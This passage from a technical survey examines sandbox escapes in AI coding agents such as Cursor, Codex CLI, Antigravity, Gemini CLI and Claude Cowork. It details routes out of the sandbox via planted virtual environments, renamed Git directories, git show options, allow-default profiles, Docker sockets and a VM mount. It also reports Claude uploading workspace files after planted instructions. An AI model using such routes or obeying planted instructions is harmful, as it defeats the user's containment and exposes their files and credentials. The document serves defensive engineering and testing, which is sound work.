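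The extension recognises a virtual environment by the files in it and searches two levels down from the top of the project, so blocking writes to `.venv`, the usual folder name, would not have stopped the attack. Lisichkin made it work from folders called `data_cache` and `build_output`. The script's log recorded Cursor's extension host, which runs outside the sandbox, as the process that started it.

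Lisichkin suggests turning off the automatic search or forbidding the agent to write the files that make up a virtual environment. The write ban would also stop the agent from setting up the virtual environments that Python projects routinely need, so changing the search seems better. Cursor fixed the flaw and published an advisory, GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c. A CVE number was still pending on July 20.

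Cursor's macOS sandbox blocked writes to `.git/config`, because settings in that file can name programs for Git to run. But Git can keep a repository's data in a folder with any name, leaving only a small `.git` file that gives the folder's location. *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) describes how the agent created such a repository, whose configuration file the rule did not match. The configuration named a program for Git to run as the helper that reports which files have changed. Cursor's Git extension detected the new repository and ran `git status` there, and Git started the program outside the sandbox.

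Cohen's helper opened the Calculator. The same request had failed in earlier tests when sent from inside the sandbox, so this was good evidence that an unsandboxed process had sent it this time.

This resembles the use of capital letters to get past Cursor's check for protected files, but resolving the path would not have fixed it. The `.git` file is an ordinary text file that only Git treats as a pointer, so resolving the new configuration file's path returns the same path. To protect Git's settings, a sandbox has to read the pointer as Git does, or the extension has to ignore such helpers when it inspects an unfamiliar repository. Pillar lists 3.0.0 as the fixed version and was waiting for a CVE number.

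Antigravity had a similar gap, even in Secure Mode, its strictest setting. Secure Mode is meant to restrict network access, prevent writes outside the workspace and run every command in a sandbox, according to *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026), an April report on a separate flaw. The agent's file tools also refuse to change certain sensitive files inside the workspace. *A time bomb in .vscode* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that the list of those files omitted one that the agent could write in Secure Mode. The editor would automatically run the commands in that file on the host when the user next opened the project.

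Google accepted this as a valid vulnerability but lowered its rating because it considered the attack difficult. Pillar lists no fix. The attack takes effect only after the user reopens the project, which most developers do every working day.

### A Git command that skipped the sandbox

Codex CLI ran commands it listed as safe without approval and outside the sandbox, assuming they could only read. The list included `git show`, which normally displays a commit. Fogel (2026), in *GitPwned*, points out that one option of this command sends its output to a file and another controls the output's text. Together, the two options let a model following planted instructions rewrite `.git/config`.

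Codex's sandbox keeps `.git` read-only, but the command ran outside the sandbox, so that protection did not apply. The new configuration named a program for Git to run when someone compared versions of a file with `git diff`. `git diff` was also on the safe list, so either Codex or the user could trigger the attack.

In Fogel's demonstration, Codex asked the user first when the model tried to download something with `curl`, but it ran the altered `git show` without asking.

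Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bug reports, at first could not reproduce the attack because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel replied that refusals are probabilistic and that the program has to be safe when the model complies. OpenAI accepted the report with a severity score of 8.6, paid a bounty and released the fix in version 0.95.0 on February 4, four weeks after Fogel reported the flaw.

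According to Mend.io's vulnerability database entry *WS-2026-0013* (2026), Codex now checks the arguments of Git commands and any settings they override, and only read-only forms can skip approval. The entry lists several other Git commands and options with the same problem, so blocking only the option used in Fogel's attack would not have fixed the others.

Mend.io says the flaw has no CVE number. Fogel's summary labels it GHSA-w5fx-fh39-j5rw, but that identifier belongs to the earlier Codex flaw, in which the model chose the writable root. That advisory lists 0.39.0 as the fixed version, so anyone who looks it up could wrongly conclude that a later version such as 0.90 is safe.

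### A profile that allows everything it does not forbid

A Seatbelt profile on macOS can deny everything by default and list what the agent needs, or allow everything by default and list what is dangerous. If the programmer forgets an entry in a deny-by-default profile, a legitimate command fails and somebody notices, whereas a missing entry in an allow-by-default profile leaves a hole while everything appears to work.

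Antigravity's sandbox profile allowed everything by default. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, used this to reach Launch Services, the part of macOS that opens applications. A program that Launch Services starts is not a descendant of the agent, so the agent's sandbox does not apply to it. To prevent such escapes, macOS marks files that a sandboxed process creates, and Launch Services refuses to start a program with the mark. However, Antigravity's profile allowed an operation that made it possible to avoid the mark. A profile that denied everything by default would have blocked that operation without needing a specific rule.

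The attack needed the terminal sandbox on, Secure Mode off and the agent set to run commands without asking. Secure Mode is on by default, but this configuration is plausible because a user tired of approving commands may well turn on the sandbox to avoid doing so. Google again called the finding valid but lowered its rating because the attack was difficult. Pillar lists no fix for this one either.

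### Why access to the Docker socket is so powerful

Many developers use Docker to run a project's database or tests in containers. The `docker` command sends requests to a background service, the Docker daemon, which runs the containers. These requests go through the Docker socket, a special file that programs use to exchange messages. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) explains that the daemon runs as root, the administrator account, and will share any host folder with a container if asked. Docker's own documentation therefore says that only trusted users should control the daemon.

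Suppose Ana's agent runs in a sandbox on Linux that lets commands connect to the socket:

1. A sandboxed command tries to change `/home/ana/.zshrc`. The kernel refuses, because the file is outside the writable roots.
2. The command asks the Docker daemon for a container in which Ana's home folder is writable.
3. The daemon starts the container. It was running before the agent started, so the sandbox doesn't limit it.
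4. A process in the container changes `.zshrc`.

The kernel enforced the sandbox's rules throughout. The command only sent a message, and the daemon was allowed to do the rest. The daemon is another confused deputy, with far more authority than Claude Code's unsandboxed file tools, which have only Ana's rights. Making the socket read-only in the sandbox's file list is not a dependable fix, because the danger comes from requests sent through the socket, not from changes to the file.

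On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs the daemon inside a Linux virtual machine, so root there is not root on the Mac. But it also shares the user's files with the virtual machine. Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, reports that a container with extended privileges could use this sharing to read and write the whole home folder. The request that started the container named only a folder the sandbox already permitted, so a filter that checked the folders in the request would have allowed it.

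Lisichkin found the same exposure in Cursor, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and says that their profiles all start by denying everything. The exposure required Docker Desktop to be running and the sandbox to allow network access, because macOS treats a connection to a socket as a network operation. Ana might turn on network access so that the agent can download packages, without knowing that this also lets the agent reach Docker.

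The three vendors responded differently. Cursor rated the flaw as high and fixed it. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-73218* (2026), published on August 11, very probably describes the same flaw. It gives a CVSS 4.0 score of 7.7 and lists 3.0.0 as the fixed version. It also lists the Dev Containers CLI, an additional tool, as a requirement. Lisichkin's account uses only the ordinary Docker command, so older versions may be unsafe even without the tool.

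OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was not intended and paid for the report, but classed it as informational and declined to assign a CVE because the attack depends on the user's configuration. It said that in its current permissions model, a network proxy blocks access to any socket that the active profile does not allow. Lisichkin, however, reports escaping the sandbox after turning on network access alone. The test may have used an older version or the older kind of settings. If OpenAI's description holds for current versions, its position is reasonable, because a user would have to allow the Docker socket explicitly and could not expose it just by turning on network access.

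The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already describes the risks. That answer is weak because the product's default macOS sandbox profile leaves the network open, so a user who simply turns on the sandbox may already meet the network condition. AI-Jail, an independent sandbox tool, had the same problem, but its developer responded by making Docker access opt-in, with an explicit warning.

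### SharedRoot and the folders shared with a virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work rather than coding, but its desktop version also runs code that is supposed to reach only the folders the user has chosen. To enforce this limit, it runs the code in a Linux virtual machine, which should be a stronger barrier than a sandbox on the Mac itself.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* says that the user's selected workspace and the `.claude` folder are mounted in the virtual machine and "nothing else on the host is visible". On July 23, 2026, Accomplish AI disclosed SharedRoot, an attack that contradicts this for Macs. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM* reports that the virtual machine had a writable mount exposing the entire host file system. The researchers could use this mount to read files across the Mac,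 including SSH keys and cloud credentials.

The attack needed root access inside the virtual machine, which it gained through a flaw in the Linux kernel, before it could get out through the mount. Anthropic's statement may therefore have been true of the ordinary Linux account that Anthropic says Claude's code uses, but not of the machine as a whole.

The sandbox should have held despite a kernel flaw of this type. Anthropic's account lists six isolation mechanisms and says that two are enforced outside the guest kernel, so they would hold even if the agent became root in the virtual machine. Anthropic deliberately kept the other four minimal because the outer two provide most of the protection. Pluto Security, which analyzed Cowork independently, similarly found that a service inside the virtual machine ran as root with its hardening options off, and concluded that the boundary is the virtual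 machine itself. With that design, the Mac has to control which folders the virtual machine can reach. If the Mac shares everything and relies on Linux in the guest to hide most of it, one guest kernel flaw exposes the user's files. The direct fix is for the Mac to share only the folders the user has connected.

The attack took little effort from the user. TechRadar reported that Oren Yomtov, principal security researcher at Accomplish AI, said the team connected a folder to a new session and sent one short message. Accomplish AI estimated that about 500,000 macOS users were running Cowork locally.

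Anthropic now runs Cowork sessions on its own servers by default. Code that escapes the sandbox there does not land on the user's Mac, so it can't read the keys stored on it. Existing desktop deployments can still run sessions locally, without this protection, and TechRadar says these users have to tighten their own configuration to reduce the risk.

Even a correctly limited share would not confine everything Cowork does locally. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* says that the agent's main program runs directly on the device, where it reads and writes files in connected folders and runs local MCP servers. The application's permission system controls that access. Anthropic originally ran the main program inside the virtual machine, but moved it out because Cowork was unusable whenever the machine failed to start.

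### Whether these count as sandbox escapes

Pillar's title calls all seven findings sandbox escapes, but two articles question the term. Techzine's *Researchers bypass sandbox security in Cursor, Codex, and Gemini CLI* describes them as a problem of trust, not a classic escape, and The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* has a passage headed "The escape that isn't one". In a narrow sense, their objection is correct for most of the findings. For example, when Cursor's Git extension runs a planted helper, the agent's process has gained no new rights, and the kernel has blocked everything it was configured to block.

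Cohen argues that any command an agent wants to run on the host should go through the sandbox and the approval rules, so a hook that runs the same command without them defeats the sandbox's purpose. This view matches the official title of CVE-2026-48124, which describes the flaw as a "sandbox escape".

The vendors' objections were mostly about other things:

| Route out of the sandbox | Product | Identifier | Fixed in | Vendor's response |
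|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hook in Claude Code's format | Cursor | CVE-2026-48124 | 3.0.0 | Accepted, high severity |
| Python interpreter in the project | Cursor | GHSA-p9g2-cr55-cw9c, CVE pending in July | Fixed, version not given | Accepted |
| Git data under another name | Cursor | CVE pending in July | 3.0.0 | Accepted |
| File that the editor runs on opening | Antigravity | None | No fix listed | Valid, but downgraded as difficult |
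| Git command on the safe list | Codex CLI | WS-2026-0013, no CVE | 0.95.0 | Accepted, high severity, with a bounty |
| Profile that allows by default | Antigravity | None | No fix listed | Valid, but downgraded as difficult |
| Docker socket | Cursor | CVE-2026-73218 | 3.0.0 | Accepted, high severity |
| Docker socket | Codex CLI | None | No specific fix listed | Informational, with a bounty |
| Docker socket | Gemini CLI | None | No fix listed | Already documented |

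Pillar's summary lists the Docker finding as fixed but cites an advisory from Cursor. The Next Web says three vendors have released patches, while Pillar's individual reports describe fixes from only two, Cursor and OpenAI.

In refusing or downgrading reports, OpenAI cited the default configuration, and Google cited the difficulty of the attack or the existence of a warning. Neither argued that the process had stayed inside the sandbox. Their arguments concern how serious a flaw is and who should prevent it, and a vendor could also make them about an ordinary escape.

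Anthropic has described a failure in its Cowork product in similar terms. Cowork needs to reach Anthropic's servers, so its network rules allowed those connections. A malicious file in the workspace contained an attacker's API key and instructions to use it, and Claude uploaded other workspace files to the attacker's account. Anthropic wrote that "the sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", but it treated this as a flaw and added a proxy that accepts only the session's own credentials.

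Judging a sandbox by effects alone can count normal use of a coding agent as an escape. If the agent edits Ana's code and she later runs the tests in her own terminal, the agent's work runs outside the sandbox. No sandbox could prevent this without making that work useless. But Ana chose to run the code and could have read it first, whereas in Cursor's three editor flaws, the vendor's own product ran the agent's file without asking the user.

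That seems the best definition of an escape, and it covers those three flaws and the automatic file in Antigravity. Docker Desktop is another company's program, but the agent's vendor decides whether a sandboxed command can connect to it. The remaining cases hardly depend on the definition, because Codex ran the Git command outside the sandbox from the start, Antigravity's profile failed to restrict the command, and in SharedRoot, code inside the virtual machine reached the host's files directly.

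The label also affects which problems users learn about. A company that checks its software against the CVE database will find the Docker problem in Cursor, which an update fixes. The database has no entry for Pillar's reports of the same problem in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, where safety depends on the user's settings.

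## Building and testing a boundary that holds

Many of the file tool flaws happened because a program checked a path and then gave the same path to the kernel, which looked it up again. A safer tool looks up each name only once, after which it can use a file descriptor, a number the kernel returns when a program opens a file or folder. The descriptor keeps referring to that file or folder even if another process renames it or puts a link in its old place.

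### One lookup from the root to the file

In simplified form, a tool that edits existing files could work like this:

```
at session start:
    root = open_folder(canonical(folder where the user started))

function open_existing(path):
    names = path relative to the session root, split into names
    if names is empty or contains "..": refuse
    d = root
    for each name except the last:
        d = open_folder(name, inside d, refuse links)
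    f = open_file(last name, inside d, refuse links, keep contents)
    if f is not a regular file, or has several hard links: refuse
    return f
    # any error on the way: refuse
```

1. The program takes the root from the user's starting folder, before the model has produced any output. No tool call can change it.
2. It opens that folder once and keeps the descriptor for the whole session.
3. For each request, it opens one folder at a time, always relative to the folder it has just opened.
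4. Any error ends the request. The program never falls back to the path as text.
5. The tool reads or writes through `f` and does not use the path again.

Suppose a sandboxed process tries to replace `reports` in Ana's project with a link to `private`, as in the August race in Claude Code. If it does so before the program opens `reports`, the program finds a link and refuses. If it does so afterwards, `d` still refers to the original folder, so the edit goes there. If the process moves the original folder, the edit goes to its new location, which must be somewhere the process could already write.

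For a new file, the program uses exclusive creation relative to `d`. If a folder is missing, the program creates it inside `d` and then opens it, again refusing links.

A program must not empty a file until it has finished checking it. Many programs open a file for writing in a mode that empties it immediately, so the contents are already lost if a later check fails. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) describes a command runner called ShellPlan that opens the target without emptying it, confirms that it is a regular file with only one name, and only then clears it. ShellPlan also opens the file in non-blocking mode so that a pipe planted in the workspace cannot make it hang.

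Combining the check and the use in one operation is a standard defence against such races, according to *Atomicity for Agents* (2026). A function that returns an approved path as text, like `safe_join` in the MCP toolkit, does not prevent them, because the path may point to a different file by the time it is used. In *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, Naeem and Henry (2026) describe the same weakness in a library that container software uses. A coding agent could reintroduce the problem by editing a file safely and then passing its name to an unsandboxed formatter.

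### What Linux and macOS provide

Linux can do the whole lookup in one call, `openat2`, available since kernel 5.6. The program supplies a folder's descriptor, a path and rules for resolving the path. According to the Linux manual's *openat2(2)*, the rule `RESOLVE_BENEATH` makes the call fail if any step leaves the folder. Unlike the loop above, the rule allows relative links that stay inside. It rejects every absolute link, even one that leads back into the workspace.

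The call can also fail because something moved during the lookup and the kernel could not confirm that a ".." had stayed inside the boundary. The program may retry, but if the error persists it has to refuse the operation.

An older flag, `O_NOFOLLOW`, is much weaker, because it refuses a link only in the last part of the path.

`RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` is a poor choice for a file tool because it treats the workspace as the root directory. A link to `/home/ana/private` then leads to `home/ana/private` inside `shop`. The agent stays inside the workspace, but it may silently create or read a different file from the one the link names. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` returns an error instead, which is more useful to Ana.

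| Protection | Linux | macOS |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a link in the last part of the path | `O_NOFOLLOW` | `O_NOFOLLOW` |
| Refuse a link anywhere in the path | `openat2` with `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY` |
| Refuse a path that leaves the open folder | `openat2` with `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH` |
| Refuse a file with several hard links | Read the link count after opening the file | `O_UNIQUE` |
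| Refuse a path that crosses a mount | `openat2` with `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | No such flag in the manual |

The System Calls Manual's *OPEN(2)* describes the macOS flags, but an agent has to confirm that the user's system supports them. On Linux, the older `openat` call ignores unknown flags, so a missing protection can go unnoticed, whereas `openat2` returns an error. On a kernel without `openat2`, the program should use the folder-by-folder loop instead of an ordinary open.

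According to the February 2026 edition of the Linux manual, the standard C library has no ready-made function for `openat2`, so a program has to make the system call itself. The usual file functions in Node.js take paths rather than folder descriptors, so an agent written in JavaScript would probably need a small native component. This extra work may partly explain why so many agents compare path strings instead.

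Operating systems can also implement the rule incorrectly. According to the Linux manual, FreeBSD's first version, `O_BENEATH`, had a bug that made it "effectively insecure", and FreeBSD 13 introduced a replacement.

### Hard links, mounts and dangerous files inside the root

A hard link is a second name for the same file. Unlike a symbolic link, it contains no path to follow. If `shop/ledger.txt` is a hard link to Ana's accounts file, its canonical path is still in `shop`, and `RESOLVE_BENEATH` accepts it. Git does not store hard links, so one cannot arrive with a cloned repository, but a process on the machine may be able to create one. Path-based sandboxes have the same gap. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions for agent programs, lists an existing hard link as one way to read a file that a sandbox denies by path.

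Refusing every file with several hard links would interfere with ordinary work. The JavaScript package manager pnpm, for example, saves space by hard-linking packages from a shared store into each project, and the agent often has good reason to read a library's source code. The tool can reasonably refuse to edit those files in place, because the edit could change the same package in Ana's other projects. It can also make the edit safely by using the open folder's descriptor to write a new file and rename it over the old one. This gives the project its own copy and leaves the shared one unchanged.

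A mount can make a folder from elsewhere appear inside the workspace. Creating one normally requires more rights than a repository's author has, so mounts usually come from the user or the container's setup. `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` blocks paths that cross them, but the Linux manual advises making this optional because mounts are common. Allowing mounts the user set up seems reasonable, provided none exposes more than the user intended.

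Safe opening also does not protect dangerous files inside the root, such as `.git/config`. ShellPlan refuses writes to any folder laid out like Git's data, whatever its name, which addresses the trick Cohen used against Cursor. In Li's tests, ShellPlan protected all eight Git targets but was too strict for everyday development, allowing only two of 20 ordinary writes in the workspace, or four with a looser policy.

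### Three places to enforce the boundary

An agent's developer can put the checks in the agent's own code, or run both commands and file tools in one operating-system sandbox. A user can also run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine. The table assumes that each design works as intended.

| Flaw | Checks in the agent's code | One sandbox for commands and file tools | Container or virtual machine |
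|---|---|---|---|
| File tool accepts a neighbouring folder | Stop it by comparing whole names | Stops the write, and the read if reads are limited | Stops it unless the user shared that folder |
| Link leads outside | Stop it for file tools only | Stops the write, and the read if reads are limited | The outside file is absent unless the user shared it |
| Link changes after the check | Stop it if the tool uses descriptors | Stops the write, and the read if reads are limited | The outside file is absent unless the user shared it |
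| Model chooses the root | Stop it if the program fixes the root | Enforces the wrong root | Stops it if the user chose the shared folders beforehand |
| Command plants settings for the next session | Leave it | Stops it if the settings path is read-only, even when missing | Contains it if the next session also runs inside |
| Host editor runs a project file | Leave it for shell commands | Stops it only for files on the protected list | Leaves it |
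| Command reaches the Docker socket | Leave it | Stops it if the sandbox blocks the socket | Stops it unless the user shares the socket |

### How well checks on commands and deny rules work

Checks in the agent's code are lightweight and work on any operating system, but they are unreliable for shell commands. Li counted 171 public advisories between July 2025 and October 2026 about ways to bypass shell command approval, 113 in OpenClaw and 58 in ten better-known agents.

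Li also tested the command checkers of eight agents. Each test ran a command in a real shell in an isolated container and recorded which files changed and which programs started. Li counted a failure when an agent's checker allowed a command that broke a read-only policy. One set of 55 cases used only common inspection programs, some of which have options that can write files or start other programs. The checkers wrongly allowed between nine (Continue) and 47 (Qwen Code) of these cases. Li reported the new flaws to the vendors on November 22, so many may still be unfixed.

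ShellPlan reads the command only once, turning the text into a plan that it checks and runs directly without a shell. It allowed none of 4,174 attack cases. In a separate test, ten models completed 74 of 100 harmless tasks with ShellPlan and 93 without it. Smaller models accounted for most of the difference, and six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks.

Li's study did not cover reads of secret files, which are what most deny rules are for. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, studied those in a Claude Code installation used to develop a flow solver. The compiler needed some proprietary source files that the agent was not supposed to read. Roy listed 15 ways the contents could reach the model:

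| Protection in this installation | Ways to read the file | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deny rules and sandbox | 2 | A direct read by a recognised command |
| Sandbox only | 7 | A script, a symbolic link, the shell's own file handling |
| Deny rules only | 1 | The built-in file-reading tool |
| Neither | 5 | Build recipes, compiler output, version history, hooks, MCP servers |

This analysis is based mostly on documentation and rules. The agent was refused on the two routes Roy tried, but Roy did not try the other 13. An exercise in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) covers one of them, a script that reads a fake secret, and confirms that a deny rule stops the script only when the sandbox is on.

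Roy's case is also harder than most, because the build needs the protected files. If no build needs Ana's `.env`, the sandbox can deny it to the compiler and build recipes as well. Hooks and MCP servers could still read it, and Git's history would contain a copy if Ana had ever committed it.

Blocking reads by listing commands takes constant work. Over five weeks, Roy's deny list grew from 14 rules to 586, although it still protected the same two paths, a folder and a file. The last revision added no new command names, but it fixed 15 commands that had been blocked for the folder and not for the file. Nothing had checked that the same commands were blocked for both paths.

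The rules also interfered with ordinary work. Roy counted 64 refusals over seven weeks, and 54 of them blocked a chain of commands because of one part. Only four were classed as involving a protected file, though Roy calls that a minimum.

Protecting files from every tool is difficult, even for someone who has written a rule requiring it. Joshi's catalogue says that login keys should be hidden from commands and from every file tool in every mode, but Joshi's own agent program failed that checklist item. The program met 11 of the 30 items and failed 14, and Joshi did not test the other five.

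### How well a shared sandbox works

Codex CLI's sandbox did far better than any checker in Li's tests. In read-only mode with no allow rules, it let through no lasting file changes in the 55 cases with inspection programs, the 28 that targeted workspace files, or the 33 based on published advisories. In the mode that permits workspace writes, it protected all eight Git targets and allowed all 20 ordinary writes, of which ShellPlan had allowed two.

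The result changed when Li added allow rules for common inspection programs. A matching rule approved the command and also removed the sandbox, which affected 39, 15 and seven cases in the three sets. OpenAI may intend this, since Codex also runs commands outside the sandbox after a user approves them. But a user who has selected read-only mode is unlikely to expect a rule for a harmless-looking program to turn that mode off. Permission to run a command should not automatically include permission to leave the sandbox.

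Many products still lack this combination of controls. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, finds that OpenCode has no isolation and relies on permission rules. Anthropic's sandbox runtime comes closer to a shared sandbox for Claude Code users and can also enclose MCP servers, according to the company's *Beyond permission prompts*.

A sandbox adds little delay. Joshi measured tens of milliseconds per command, plus about 14 milliseconds with a long list of rules. Compatibility is a bigger problem, because one sandbox often cannot start inside another. When it can't, a tool that uses its own sandbox fails, and the agent has to ask permission to run the tool outside the agent's sandbox.

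Common ways of organising projects also conflict with a single writable folder:

- **Linked packages.** If Ana is developing a library and the shop together, `shop` may contain a link to the library's own folder. The agent can read it but cannot fix a bug there until she adds that folder as a root.
- **Shared caches.** Package managers keep downloads in the user's home folder, so an installation may fail when that cache is read-only. Making it writable could let one project's commands tamper with packages that another project later uses. A separate cache for the agent is safer but uses more disk space and repeats some downloads.
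- **Several repositories.** Each one needs its own root, so descriptor-based file tools have to keep one open folder per repository.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that needs neither administrator rights nor a container image. The sandbox can also undo a command's file changes, which would help if Ana found a planted file before using the project.

### Containers and virtual machines

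A container or virtual machine hides most of the user's files from the agent, so a faulty path check can expose little. But Anthropic notes that the agent can still modify any project folder the user mounts as writable. Flaws like those in Cursor's editor features would therefore remain dangerous on the host.

The isolation itself also varies. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured how much five products used the host's kernel. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own reduced kernel. gVisor is a program that handles most of the sandboxed code's requests itself instead of passing them to the host.

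| Product | Type | Kinds of host kernel request under a light load | Risky kernel features within reach, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 5 | 12 |
| E2B | MicroVM | 13 | 7 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 22 | 11 |
| gVisor | Kernel in an ordinary program | 33 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 57 | 11 |

The two measures rank the products quite differently. Arrakis made the fewest kinds of request but had the most risky features within reach, though not all of those are necessarily exploitable. The clearest difference is that Daytona's container uses the host's kernel, so code in the container can directly reach any flaw in that kernel that ordinary code can trigger. For a single developer, the choice of shared folders may matter more than the choice of product. SharedRoot exposed a Mac's files because the virtual machine could reach the entire disk.

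Most developers who use coding agents seem to run them without a sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 26 (38 percent) currently ran a sandbox and seven had stopped. Of these 33 current and former sandbox users, eight reported trouble with networking, eight with setting up their tools again, and seven with sharing files. The survey was informal, and a third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use may well be lower among ordinary developers.

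Prasakis also compared five local microVM sandboxes for Macs on 23 features. Docker Sandboxes and Prasakis's own SideKernel had 19 each, and the other three had 12. None of the five notified programs in the sandbox when a shared file changed on the host, so if Ana edits `cart.py` on the host, a test runner in the sandbox may not restart by itself.

Some research systems restore an earlier state more quickly. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that one of them, DeltaBox, saves and restores an agent's state in under ten milliseconds by storing only what changed.

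### What strict limits cost the agent

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 combinations of model and agent program on 89 terminal tasks. It ran each task as an unrestricted administrator, as an ordinary user, and under a strict policy that also limited network access and made most of the disk read-only. Under the strict policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16 to 167 percent.

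These figures probably overstate what a file boundary costs a developer. Seven of the tasks were impossible under the strict policy, which could account for up to eight points of any loss. Much of the loss also appeared as soon as the agent stopped being administrator:

| Model and program | Administrator | Ordinary user | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
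| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |

The middle column is the fairer baseline because an agent on Ana's machine normally runs as an ordinary user. Compared with that baseline, the network and file limits together lowered Luna's score by less than three points and had no measurable effect on Grok's. They raised the cost of running Grok on the full set of tasks from $82 to $123. The agents learned of the limits only when an action failed, so a product that described the limits to the model in advance might waste less effort.

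### Six regression tests

A regression test checks that an old flaw has not returned. These six tests use Ana's folders with harmless contents. A script makes the tool calls in place of the model, so the results do not depend on whether a model refuses. `shop` is the session root, and the user has granted access to nothing else.

| Test | Setup | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling folder | Ask a file tool for a file in `shop-old` | The tool refuses, returns no contents and changes nothing |
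| Link to an existing target | Put a link in `shop` to `private/accounts.txt`, then request a read and a write | The tool refuses both, and the accounts file stays the same |
| Link to a missing target | Put a link in `shop` to an unused name in `private`, then request a write | The tool refuses, and no file appears in `private` |
| Link swapped after the check | Pause an edit of `reports/summary.txt` after the check, replace `reports` with a link to `private`, then continue | The tool refuses or edits the original folder, and `private` stays the same |
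| Foreign working directory | Start a sandboxed command in `/home/ana` and have it try to write there and in `shop` | Only the write in `shop` succeeds, and `shop/.git` stays read-only |
| Absent settings file | Start in a project without agent settings, then have a command and a file tool try to create them | Neither can do so without approval, and no new hook runs in the next session |

If an agent asks the user instead of refusing, the prompt must show the resolved path, and the file must stay unchanged until the user answers. Each test also needs a similar request that should succeed, such as a normal edit in `shop`, because otherwise a broken tool that refuses everything would pass.

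The test with the swapped link is the hardest to get right, because a failed attack looks the same as a repaired program. Naeem and Henry built Chronos, a tool that pauses the program just before it uses the path, lets the attacker's change finish, and then resumes the program. On a vulnerable version of runc, a program that starts containers, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs with the pause but in only 603 of 2,000 without it. A single ordinary run would have missed the flaw about 70 percent of the time.

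Chronos reports a program as fixed only when it has evidence, such as a write to the original file or a suitable refusal. If the swap did not happen in time, it counts the run as undecided. Two simpler checkers that looked only at the final effect wrongly labelled a vulnerable version as fixed in 800 such runs. Naeem and Henry also found incomplete repairs in two established programs, chrony and rpm, by trying variants of the original attacks. For a coding agent, one useful variant would swap a folder higher in the path.

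Chronos depends on Linux, but developers can add a similar pause to a test version of an agent on macOS. If the repaired tool opens folders one at a time, the test should pause the tool both before and after it opens `reports`. If the repaired tool uses `openat2`, the test should pause it just before that call.

The settings test also needs variants that rename or move files and folders. Joshi recommends that a sandbox prevent commands from renaming a denied path or its parent folders, and from moving another file into its place. Otherwise, a command might prepare a settings folder under a harmless name and then rename it to the denied path. Joshi considers this rule necessary but had not fully tested it.

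OpenAI already runs some tests of this kind. Its April fix for symlinked roots in Codex added tests for escapes through nested links. Another change that month, in the copy of Codex at git.halfakop.ru, added sandbox tests for the file tool.

The whole suite should run for every tool that accepts a path, in every permission mode and on every supported operating system. Claude Code's flaw with the missing settings file affected Linux, so a suite that ran only on macOS could have missed it. Before the suite starts, a separate probe should confirm that the sandbox is active and stop the run if it is not, as Davidovich and colleagues did in their experiments.
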